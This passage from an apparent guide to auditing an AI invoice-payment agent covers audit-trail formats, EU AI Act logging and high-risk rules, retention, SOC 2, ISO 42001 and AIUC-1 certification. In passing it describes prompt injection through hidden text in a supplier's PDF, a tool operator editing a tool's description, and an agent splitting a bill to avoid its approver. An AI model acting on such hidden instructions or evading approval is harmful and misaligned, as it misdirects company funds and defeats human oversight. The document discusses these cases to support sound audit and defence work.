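Rao and colleagues take a broader view of monitoring, based on three workshops in 2025 and 87 papers. They divide the monitoring of deployed systems into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. A good audit trail serves several of these categories. The invoice agent's team could use the same records to count the invoices that clerks had to correct (functionality), the requests that the interface refused (security) and the seconds the approver spent on each payment (human factors). The report mainly documents difficulties, and it leaves open how often to monitor and how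 much to automate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* adds that monitoring tools have no widely accepted standards.

### The Agent Audit Trail draft and ISO/IEC 24970

Several proposals would standardise the log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format with twelve mandatory fields in every record, including the agent's identity and version, the action, its outcome, the time and the previous record's fingerprint (a hash). The software puts each record into a standard form before hashing it, so that two programs that order the fields differently get the same fingerprint.

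The format's most useful feature is a field that shows whether the software wrote a record before or after the action. Sharif argues that a refusal logged only afterwards does not prove that anything blocked the action. For systems that the EU classes as high-risk, the format therefore requires a record before every payment and expects another after it. It also recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log for any agent whose identity an outside authority has certified.

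A worked example traces a £500 transfer through six records, from the start of the session to its close, including sanctions screening and the decision to pay. An auditor could verify the order of events but could not tell who asked for the transfer or where the request came from, because the format has no field for either. Recording the model's version is optional. The payment's details appear mainly as a fingerprint, so the auditor would need the original data from another system to see who received the money.

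The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a working document to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. The "Standards Track" label in its header shows the status the author intends for it. Under the standard notice on its first page, readers should cite such drafts only as "work in progress". A vendor that advertises compliance with an "IETF agent logging standard" on the basis of this draft is claiming too much.

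Its tables of legal and standards references also need checking. They describe ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but it covers the logging of events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*.

That makes ISO/IEC 24970 the more important document for most companies. It describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logs, for use with a risk management system. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) says it reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, and StandICT.eu still listed it as a final draft in September. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. A company can design its logs with the draft in mind, but it should check that ISO has published the final text before accepting a supplier's claim of conformity.

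A European draft standard, prEN 18229-1, connects ISO/IEC 24970 to the EU AI Act. According to the German electrical engineering association VDE, the draft distinguishes changes inside an AI system, such as in its data or performance, from changes outside it, such as in its users. Companies would use risk management to decide which events to log. In June 2026 the draft was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote, so its requirements may still change.

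### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, from dates the EU has since postponed. The duties are split across three provisions.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The provider, who develops the system or has it developed | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
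| Article 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer, who uses the system | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

Article 12 requires logs to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. It lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Sharif's checklist presents items from that list as general requirements and wrongly places the six-month rule in Article 12, so a company that copied the checklist would misread its duties.

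Articles 19 and 26(6) require logs to be kept for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. The words "under its control" also matter when a vendor hosts the agent, because the customer may not control the step-by-step trace.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying suppliers' invoices, so these duties probably do not apply to the invoice agent. They could apply if the company also used the agent to judge the creditworthiness of sole traders, since assessing individuals' credit is on the list. Even for a high-risk system, the three provisions do not mention hash chains, independent logs or the person an agent represents, so an auditor might still be unable to tell from a compliant log whose words caused a payment.

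### Full logs and personal data

The investigator wants every word the model received, but those words include contact names, bank details and anything else the supplier wrote. An invoice from a sole trader is mostly personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a given purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. MeriTalk reports that the NIST workshop identified the same tension between preserving prompts and protecting the sensitive information in them.

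Sharif proposes keeping raw text out of the audit records and storing only fingerprints (hashes), which he writes cannot be reversed. That is mathematically true, but someone can still recover a short, predictable text by hashing guesses until one matches. If a request consists of the account number of one of the company's 400 suppliers and an amount of up to €5,000, specified to the cent, there are 200 million combinations, and an ordinary laptop could hash them all within minutes. The draft acknowledges that hashed records may still contain personal data.

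The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each text before hashing it, and by storing that number only with the text. Once the company deletes both, nobody can recover the text from its hash by guessing.

Deletion also has to leave the chain intact. Sharif proposes replacing a deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's number, time and original fingerprint, and setting the checking software to accept the resulting break. But an insider could use the same procedure to erase an awkward record and give privacy as the reason. Keeping personal text out of the chained records is safer, because lawful deletions then never touch the chain. The chained record would contain staff and supplier numbers, the amount and a fingerprint of the text, while the email, the PDF and the assembled text would go into a separate encrypted store. If a sole trader asks the company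 to erase her data, it can delete her emails from that store, and the chain still passes every check. The invoice itself stays in the accounts for as long as accounting law requires.

Staff numbers are still personal data, because the company knows whose they are. The log also records how long the approver looks at each payment, and the company should tell her beforehand how it will use this information.

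### How long to keep each record

Keeping every record by default is often impractical. In 2021 the US government ordered its agencies to log far more, after several lacked the records to investigate attacks such as SolarWinds. A memo of May 2026 withdrew that order. It found that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies, as quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026). The new minimum is six months in searchable form and one year in retrievable form, according to FedScoop's *Logging has entered the AI era*. This minimum binds only federal agencies, but CISA encourages others to use its guide as a benchmark.

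Storage costs hardly matter for the invoice agent. Sharif estimates up to 2,000 bytes per record, so 600 bills a month with ten records each would take at most about 12 megabytes a month. The company should limit how long it keeps the full text for privacy reasons, but it also needs to keep records long enough to investigate incidents and complete audits. Some of the 2026 incidents took between 72 days and four months to discover, so deleting the text after 30 days would be too soon. An auditor who finishes in April may also need to test a payment from January of the previous year, nearly 16 months earlier.

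An agent's memory makes it harder to decide how long to keep records. If a false note about a supplier's bank account stays in memory for a year, the email that planted it may have been deleted by the time the note does any harm. The source text for a note should therefore be kept for longer than the note itself.

| Record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chained records and the daily fingerprints | 18 months, the first six in searchable form | An annual audit can reach back almost 16 months |
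| Emails, PDFs, assembled text and the model's replies | Six months, in an encrypted store that two people must open together | Covers late discovery with some margin |
| Text behind a memory note | Until six months after the note's deletion | The note can cause a wrong payment at any time before then |
| Anything connected with an open incident, or that the auditor has sampled | Until the investigation or audit closes | Normal deletion would destroy evidence |
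| Copies in search tools and reports | No longer than the original | A forgotten copy defeats the deletion |

The head of accounts payable and whoever is responsible for data protection should approve these periods together and record their reasons, since a regulator may ask why the company kept an email for six months and not three. Once a quarter, someone who did not build the log should pick a payment from five months ago and try to answer all nine questions about it. They should then check that the full text of a payment from seven months ago has been deleted, unless one of the exceptions applies.

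## What auditors ask for and how they check the answers

The company now has a diagram, a risk register, a test report and a log for the invoice agent. An auditor compares this evidence with published criteria, and the choice of criteria determines what her conclusion means. So badges from different assurance schemes support different claims, even if a software vendor shows them side by side on its website.

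### SOC 2

SOC 2 is an attestation for companies that run systems or handle data for others. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria in *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). A company can have its controls examined in any of the five categories in the title, which all share common criteria numbered CC1 to CC9. Most questions about an agent fall under CC6 (access), CC7 (monitoring and incidents), CC8 (changes) and CC9 (business disruption and vendors).

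In a Type 1 report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether they operated effectively throughout a stated period, and describes the accountant's tests and the results. Only a Type 2 examination might catch an approval rule that somebody switched off for two weeks in August. If a vendor launched its agent in November and the period ended in December, even a Type 2 report contains at most two months of evidence about that agent.

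The company that owns the invoice agent would need a SOC 2 report if it handled invoices for other companies. Since it pays only its own bills, it is more likely to read its vendors' SOC 2 reports, though its own auditor can use the same criteria.

Readers should check which categories a report covers. A customer of an invoice-handling service, for example, should look for both security and processing integrity. The AICPA defines processing integrity as processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized", so a payment that no purchase order supports fails that definition even if nobody broke into the system. The security category also mentions incorrect processing, but the detailed criteria on checking inputs and correcting processing errors belong to processing integrity.

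The system description deserves the same attention. Management writes it, and it has its own criteria, according to an appendix published by the US Department of Labor (2022). If a vendor last revised its description before deploying an agent, the description may cover the mailbox and the payment interface accurately but omit the model between them. The accountant's opinion would then provide little information about the agent.

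The criteria are older than today's agents. Each criterion comes with "points of focus", which are examples of what a good control might include, and an accountant does not have to assess every point. AICPA revised the points in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), the revised points on access include system and service accounts. The invoice agent's credentials belong to that group, so an accountant has a clear reason to examine them, but she still has to decide what good control over an agent looks like.

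### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security. To be certified, an organisation must define a scope, assess its risks, choose controls, check whether they work and fix any problems it finds. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026) says that clauses 4 to 10, which contain the management requirements, align closely in the two standards. Both writers work for Schellman, an audit firm that sells these certifications.

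An organisation seeking ISO 42001 certification first decides whether it is a user, provider or developer of AI. The invoice agent's owner uses a vendor's model, but it also wrote the harness and instructions, so it should declare itself the developer of those parts. If it called itself only a user, it might leave controls over the agent's development to a vendor that has never seen the harness.

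The organisation then assesses the AI system's effects on people and groups as well as on the business. For example, the invoice agent could leave a sole trader unable to pay her rent by repeatedly rejecting her invoices. The company's risk register would miss this harm because it measures impact by the company's own losses. After the impact and risk assessments, the organisation selects controls from the standard's Annex A and explains its choices in a Statement of Applicability.

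The certificate covers only the AI systems and components named in its scope. If the scope lists only a customer support chatbot, a customer learns almost nothing about the invoice agent from the certificate. Even when the agent is in scope, the company sets its own level of acceptable risk. It could find that hidden text hijacks the agent in 5% of attempts, record that figure, have the right person accept the risk and keep its certificate.

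Auditors normally visit twice before certification, according to LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*. On the first visit they review documents and plan the audit, and on the second they carry out the main audit. They return for surveillance visits after issuing the certificate.

An accreditation body oversees the certification body. ANAB, the US accreditation body, lists its requirements for firms that certify against ISO 42001 in *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*. They include ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025 to add AI-specific rules to its general requirements for certification bodies. A customer who doubts a certificate can therefore complain to the accreditation body, which neither wrote the standard nor carried out the audit.

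### STAR for AI and AIUC-1

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI adds detailed security questions to an ISO certificate. Manimbo and Sigman explain that an organisation needs an ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 programme to pursue STAR certification. An organisation can reach Level 2 of STAR for AI by combining ISO 42001 certification with the AI-CAIQ questionnaire about its AI controls and a score from the Alliance's Valid-AI-ted service. They describe the result as independently validated.

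The ISO auditor visits the organisation and examines evidence, while the Valid-AI-ted score is based on answers the organisation wrote itself. A company could describe its payment rules clearly, score well, and later switch the rules off. A customer should ask to see the questionnaire as well as the badge, because the customer can check specific answers.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, describes how certification works. Auditors accredited by AIUC assess the controls on a named agent, and AIUC runs recurring technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate. The requirements deal directly with problems that the older schemes leave to the auditor's judgement, and include testing for prompt injection,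 limits on what an agent's tools can do, and outside tests of tool calls at least every three months.

Sensiba, a provisionally accredited AIUC-1 auditor, says the standard requires auditors to review production code, configuration and logs, and requires the agent to be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. It calls AIUC-1 the only certification that requires both. Sensiba has a commercial interest in the standard, but its description matches the published text, and none of the other schemes discussed here requires anyone to attack the agent.

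| Scheme | Who issues the result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | An accounting firm | The controls have a suitable design | Whether they worked |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | An accounting firm | The controls worked during the period, apart from any listed exceptions | Failures outside the sample or the period |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A certification body | The company has a working process for managing security risks | Whether that process considered prompt injection |
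| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | The company has a working process for managing the risks of the AI systems in scope | How often the agent fails |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | The Cloud Security Alliance | The company has ISO 42001 certification and gave good answers to a detailed questionnaire | Whether each control matches its description |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | An auditor checked controls on a named agent, and AIUC tested the agent | How the agent behaves with other tools, data or permissions |

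### Ten questions and the answers that fail

Auditors and customers' reviewers need to ask much the same questions about an agent whichever scheme they use. The last column links each question to SOC 2's criteria and to the headings in ISO 42001's Annex A. Those headings cover internal organisation (A.3), resources (A.4), the system's life cycle (A.6), data (A.7), information for interested parties (A.8), use (A.9) and third parties (A.10). Neither document contains the questions in this form, so the links are judgements.

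| Question | Evidence that answers it | An answer that fails | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents exist? | The inventory, matched against every credential in the payment interface's log | "We only use approved AI products" | CC6.1; A.4 |
| Who owns each one? | A named person and a recent decision that this person made about the agent | "The AI team" | CC5.3; A.3 |
| What may it do, and who approved that? | Permissions exported from the database and the payment interface, with the approval for each | The developer's instructions to the model | CC6.3; A.9 |
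| What untrusted text reaches it? | The data flow diagram, checked against the assembled text from one real run | "All our email goes through a secure gateway" | CC6.6, PI1.2; A.7 |
| How does the company approve changes to the model and the prompt? | A test result and an approval for each version that appears in the log | "The vendor keeps the model up to date" | CC8.1; A.6 |
| What did the company test? | A report with the version, the attempts, the failures and the retest | "It blocks 99% of attacks" | CC4.1; A.6 |
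| What does it log? | The full record of a payment that the auditor picks | A screenshot of a dashboard | CC7.2; A.6 |
| How does the company stop it? | The timed record of a drill in which the duty manager revoked the credential and froze payments | "We can switch off the server" | CC7.4; A.6 |
| What went wrong? | A list of incidents and near-misses, compared with the requests that the interface refused | "We have had no incidents" | CC7.3, CC7.5; A.8 |
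| What does the vendor vouch for? | The vendor's full report, with its scope, period and exceptions, and a list of what the customer must do | The badge on the vendor's website | CC9.2; A.10 |

Most of the failing answers may be true. The company may have a secure email gateway, but the gateway lets a supplier's PDF through because the supplier is genuine. A similar problem arises with CC6.8, which calls for controls against "unauthorized or malicious software". An inattentive auditor could accept a malware scanner's report as evidence, but the scanner would let through a PDF that contains only a sentence addressed to the model, because the PDF has no malicious software in it.

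The auditor should ask for an export of the permissions made while she watches, because a spreadsheet prepared in advance may list the intended permissions instead of the actual ones. CC6.3 refers to least privilege and segregation of duties, so she should also check whether the agent or its owner can edit the approved supplier list. AICPA's points of focus for CC7.2 mention "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel", which is close to what an agent does when it splits a bill to avoid the approver. Although the agent isn't personnel, an auditor can reasonably ask how the company would detect that.

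CC8.1 applies to changes in "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures". An agent's instructions could count as software or as a procedure, and a company might have listed them as neither. AIUC-1 explicitly requires a named approver for changes that include the choice of model, material changes to the developer's main prompt and any other change that shifts test performance by around 10%.

The auditor should start from the versions of the instructions recorded in the log and work back to the approvals. If she started from the register of approved changes, she would miss any unapproved change, because it would not be listed there. Suppose the log contains payments made under versions 40, 41 and 42, but the register has approvals only for 40 and 42. Version 41 was used without approval, and she can use the log to identify the payments it affected.

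Auditors should compare an answer of "no incidents" with other records. If the payment interface refused 37 requests during the year, somebody should be able to explain them. All of them may have come from misread order numbers. But if nobody has looked at them, the company doesn't know whether it had any incidents, and the auditor would have a finding under CC7.3, which requires the company to evaluate security events.

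### One audit test of the invoice agent

The auditor now tests the claim that payments on a single purchase order never total more than €5,000 without a person's approval. In this invented example, the agent made 7,200 payments in a year, and 360 of them needed approval.

Before the auditor picks payments to test, she checks that the list she will pick from is complete. She asks the bank, not the company, for every payment from every account in the company's name, and matches this list to the payment interface's log in both directions. A payment in the bank's list but not in the log may have bypassed the interface. An entry in the log with no match at the bank may be a failed payment or a false record. Suppose the bank lists 7,203 payments and the log has 7,200. The company says a clerk made the other three by hand on the bank's website. The auditor asks for the bank's record of who logged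 in, because the same gap would appear if someone had stolen the agent's access to the bank and used it to make the payments.

She then uses the amounts to identify the payments that needed approval. She adds up all payments against each purchase order, so that two payments of €4,500 count as one of €9,000, and gets the 360. Filtering the log for payments with an approval would be easier, but it would remove the unapproved payments she is looking for.

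She picks 25 of these herself, at random. She spreads the sampling over the year because the company deletes emails and assembled text after six months unless an auditor has sampled them. If she picked the whole sample in January, the emails and text behind the previous spring's payments would already be gone.

She traces each payment to three things.

| Trace to | What she compares | What counts as an exception |
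|---|---|---|
| A permission | The payment rules and the token that applied at the time, and the approval for that version of the rules | Nobody approved the version, or the token allowed more than this payment |
| An approval | The time of release, the list of authorised approvers on that day, and the person who placed the order | The release came after the payment, the approver had no authority, or she had placed the order herself |
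| A log | The record's fingerprint, the daily fingerprints that the auditor received during the year, and the stored email | The fingerprints do not match, or the email is missing |

If all 25 sampled payments pass, the calculation used for clean security tests applies here too. If 11.3% of the payments were exceptions, a random sample of 25 would contain none about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, the auditor can therefore rule out only exception rates above about 11%, so around 40 of the 360 payments could still lack a proper approval.

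If one of the 25 payments fails, the limit rises to about 18%. She needs to find out why it failed, not just replace it with another payment and carry on, since the cause may affect many others. If an administrator had switched off the approval rule for two weeks in August and 14 of the 360 payments went out unapproved, a sample of 25 would have a 36% chance of missing all of them.

A larger sample lowers the limit slowly, and the auditor would need 59 clean payments to bring it down to 5%. With only 360 payments, it makes more sense to check them all with a short program that matches each one to an approval and compares the times. The program would find all 14 from August if their approvals were missing. The auditor can then use her sample of 25 to check what the program can't, such as whether the approver saw the original invoice and whether the stored email supports the payment.

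A few test requests are enough to check the payment rules themselves, provided that nobody changed the rules during the year without approval. This depends on the company's control over changes, because an administrator who can edit the rules without leaving a record can switch them off after the auditor's test and restore them before the next one.

None of this measures how well the model resists attack. If one invoice in a thousand contained hidden instructions, a random sample of 25 would have about a 2.5% chance of including one. The 25 clean payments mainly show that the approval process worked on ordinary business. To test resistance, people have to attack the agent on purpose, and AIUC-1 requires such tests for certification.

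### AIUC-1 and conflicts of interest

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is a useful outside assessment of the scheme. He has worked on security products and written about compliance certifications for many years. He considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, but he has doubts about who decides what to test and who profits from the result.

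According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. AIUC proposed a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary in July 2026, but that would not stop a vendor from submitting its safest product. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. SOC reports have the same weakness, and Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened their credibility.

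AIUC accredits its own auditors for AIUC-1, whereas an ISO 42001 certifier can get accreditation from a separate body. Schellman mentions its ANAB accreditation when announcing that it is the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, but that accreditation covers its ISO 42001 work. Schellman also says on its AIUC-1 page that it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant, and has no conflicts of interest. Refusing consulting work removes one conflict, because the firm never audits its own advice, but it still depends on fees from the companies it audits and, for AIUC-1 audits, on accreditation from AIUC.

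AIUC's own position is harder to defend because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. When it launched with $15 million in funding, Fortune (2025) described its goal as building insurance, audit and certification for AI agents. Its investors include a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models could run inside the agents that AIUC certifies. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that the arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares it with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

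AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they bear the loss if they certify a weak agent and it causes one. This is partly convincing. An insurer has to pay valid claims, whereas a rating agency did not have to compensate investors whenever a highly rated bond failed. An insurer also learns from claims which controls failed, and can improve its tests accordingly.

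How strongly this discourages lenient passes depends on the amounts involved. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC would earn €60,000 from passing a doubtful agent whose weaknesses add three percentage points to the yearly chance of a claim. With cover of €1 million, the expected extra cost is €30,000 a year, so AIUC still profits from passing the agent in the first year. With cover of €5 million, the expected extra cost is €150,000 a year, and AIUC does better by refusing.

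How much insurance disciplines AIUC also depends on who carries the loss. According to the notes to GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast episode with one of AIUC's founders, the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London. If other insurers there carry most of the risk, AIUC loses less money directly from a bad certificate, but it could later lose their support, which would be serious for a young company. Insurance can discipline AIUC only for losses that a policy covers. A vendor might hold a certificate without buying cover, or its customer's loss might exceed the limit.

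AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warned that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence". It also said that financial institutions should be free to use other frameworks or methods. Disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest, but it gives customers grounds to ask AIUC how many certificates it has refused or withdrawn, what share of an insured loss it bears, and whether an unconnected firm has repeated any of its tests. The answers would be better evidence than the criticism or the founders' reply.

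A customer should also read the requirements behind a certificate. AIUC-1 separates what a company should do from what it may do. Transaction limits are in the first group, which suits the invoice agent well. The second group includes human approval for sensitive tools and monitoring for unauthorised changes to a tool's description after its first approval. A certified agent could therefore still be open to the attack in which the operator of the currency tool edits its description. Mechanisms that let users pause or stop an agent are also optional, although AIUC-1 lists the ability to freeze a system as an example of a suitable measure in a security breach plan.

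Zeltser advises customers to identify the exact agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. He also suggests asking for the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### What no scheme here certifies

None of these schemes certifies that an agent fails less often than a stated rate. An accountant can report exceptions in a sample, and AIUC-1 calls for regular attacks, records of the results and repairs. But AIUC-1's published requirements for adversarial testing and tool-call testing set no maximum success rate for attackers, so a certified agent could have resisted every attack or only most of them. Customers have to ask for the attack success rate and the number of attempts.

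None of them determines whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AIUC leaves that decision to the organisation that deploys the agent, and says that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. For the invoice agent, the chief financial officer still has to decide whether the company can tolerate €20,000 a day going to the wrong account, whatever certificates its suppliers hold.

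A vendor's certificate does not cover what a customer does with the product. Suppose the model's vendor has a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report and both ISO certificates, but the invoice agent's owner gives the agent a payment credential with no limit. The agent can then empty the account even though every document is accurate. AIUC also argues to financial institutions that a provider's certificates and model reports can inform a customer's checks but can't show that the customer has set up its own system properly.

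Certificates go out of date for the same reasons as test results. The invoice agent's owner might change the prompts, tools and approval thresholds within a month, but an annual certificate would still carry its original date. AIUC lists all three among the changes that should prompt a new assessment, so the owner should tell its auditor when it makes them.

A SOC 2 report does not show that the company has obeyed the law. The AICPA says accountants generally do not use its criteria to report on compliance with laws, regulations or contracts, and directs them to a separate attestation standard for that work.

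## What laws and government guidance require

A SOC 2 report doesn't cover legal compliance, so the invoice agent's owner has to work out separately which rules apply. A law binds the people and companies it addresses, while guidance is voluntary unless a customer writes it into a contract. A regulator may still compare a company's conduct with the guidance after an incident. Vendors tend to call both laws and guidance "requirements", so a company that reads their checklists can easily spend its time on a voluntary framework and miss a legal duty.

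### When an agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever they are based. A company that builds an agent for its own use under its own name is both a provider and a deployer. This describes the invoice agent's owner, which wrote the harness and the instructions. A company that bought a finished agent would normally be only a deployer.

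A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that must be assessed by an outside body under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Or its intended purpose can match one of the uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply both tests.

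| Question | Invoice agent | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | The model infers from text which payment to request | Yes |
| Is it a regulated product or a safety component of one? | It pays bills, and a failure endangers nobody's health or safety | No |
| Is its purpose on the Annex III list? | The list has no entry for matching invoices or paying suppliers | No |
| Do the company's own documents describe a wider purpose? | The inventory entry limits the agent to matching invoices and scheduling payments | No |

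The invoice agent is therefore not high-risk. The Annex III list is closed, so the amount of money an agent handles can't put it on the list.

The limits the team built don't affect the classification either. The European Commission treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a purpose is on the list, so having a person approve payments above €5,000 would not keep a listed system out of the high-risk class. Dividing the work between two sessions wouldn't either, because the draft treats linked components as one system and expressly includes agents that work together.

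The wording of an agent's inventory entry can affect whether the agent is classed as high-risk. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, warns that this approach could bring providers and deployers of general-purpose agents under the high-risk rules. An agent described as "an assistant for all finance and staffing tasks" would be much more likely to be classed as high-risk than one that "matches invoices and schedules payments", even if both ran the same software.

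Some listed uses are exempt, for instance when the system performs only a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The invoice agent doesn't need it, because its purpose isn't on the list.

### What could change the answer

Credit checks are the most obvious extension for a finance agent. Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, except those used to detect financial fraud. An agent that assesses only companies, using their accounts, is outside it. The draft is less clear about sole traders. The European Commission counts them as natural persons even when they act in business, but in one example it places a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business outside the category if the system uses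 only business data.

The purpose of the check also matters. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reads the draft as covering credit checks that decide access to essential services, such as housing, electricity or a basic bank account. A company that checks whether a freelance designer is solvent before paying her a deposit is not deciding her access to any of these. On that reading, the invoice agent might fall outside the high-risk class even if it runs a credit check on a sole trader, but the company should take legal advice before relying on a draft.

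An agent can more easily fall into the employment category by accident. Annex III includes systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or evaluate their performance in a working relationship. If the accounts department asked the agent to rate freelancers by how often they deliver late and to choose who gets the next job, that could well be a listed use. A model that rated the approver, who is also a worker, by how long she looked at each payment could be high-risk. A log that only stores those times is not an AI system.

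A company that changes the purpose of a bought agent in this way becomes its provider. The July 2026 amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), require the original provider to supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. The original provider doesn't have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The buyer would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the information it needs to meet them, so it should check for such a clause before adding a use.

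The final guidelines may differ from the draft. The newsletter article *Draft high-risk guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026) reports that the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The company should keep a dated record of its reasoning and review it whenever somebody adds a tool or changes the agent's purpose.

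The Act still places some duties on the owner and provider of an agent outside the high-risk class. The owner must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the amended Article 4 does not require any particular level of knowledge. If an agent deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI. The invoice agent does not deal directly with people, because the team removed its ability to send email when they limited its permissions. The GDPR applies to the personal data the agent handles, whatever its class under the Act.

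### What Articles 9, 11 and 15 would require

If the agent did become high-risk, its owner could reuse much of the work already done, but not without changes.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse, update the assessment with what it learns after launch, and adopt measures against the risks. It must remove risks through design where technically feasible, then control those that remain, and then inform and train the people who use the system. The team's own ranking of controls follows a similar order, with removing a capability first.

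The relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the risk register would have to cover harm to outsiders, as it would for ISO 42001. If a high-risk version of the agent chose between freelancers, one entry would cover a freelancer who gets no work because the agent misread her delivery dates.

Article 9 also requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Like the assurance schemes, it sets no maximum failure rate, but it requires the provider to choose one before testing. A team that ran 600 attacks, saw six succeed and then declared 1% acceptable would have set its threshold too late. If the threshold were 0.1%, even 600 attacks with no successes could not show that the agent met it, because the upper limit on the failure rate would still be about 0.5%.

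Article 11 requires technical documentation before the system enters service, and Annex IV lists its contents. The company would already have many of the items on that list.

| Annex IV asks for | What the team already has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the system, its purpose and its versions | The inventory entry | Instructions for the deployer |
| Its architecture and how the parts fit together | The data flow diagram | The reasons for the main design choices |
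| Test procedures, metrics and signed, dated reports | The red-team report | Thresholds set in advance; results for groups of people the system affects |
| Cyber security measures | The payment rules and credential limits | Little |
| The risk management system | The risk register | Risks to people outside the company |
| A plan for monitoring after launch | The audit trail and the weekly fixed tests | A written plan that says who reviews what |

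Smaller companies can provide these elements in a simplified form. The amended Article 11 extends this option from small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps", the next size up. It also requires the bodies that assess conformity to accept the Commission's form. Companies using this option can give less detail, but their documentation must still show that the system complies.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cyber security. A high-risk system must resist attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The article lists attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but a supplier who hides a payment instruction in a PDF is clearly trying to alter the agent's output. The article requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a system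 might comply even if its model sometimes follows hidden text, provided its payment interface blocks the request.

The July amendments add a shortcut for products also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of hardware and software products. If a high-risk system meets that law's essential requirements, it counts as meeting the cyber security part of Article 15, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers that part. This would help a vendor that sells invoice agents more than a company that builds its own.

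Logging is a separate duty under Articles 12, 19 and 26(6).

### The new dates and the late standards

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for products under Annex I. The amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the delay mainly to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

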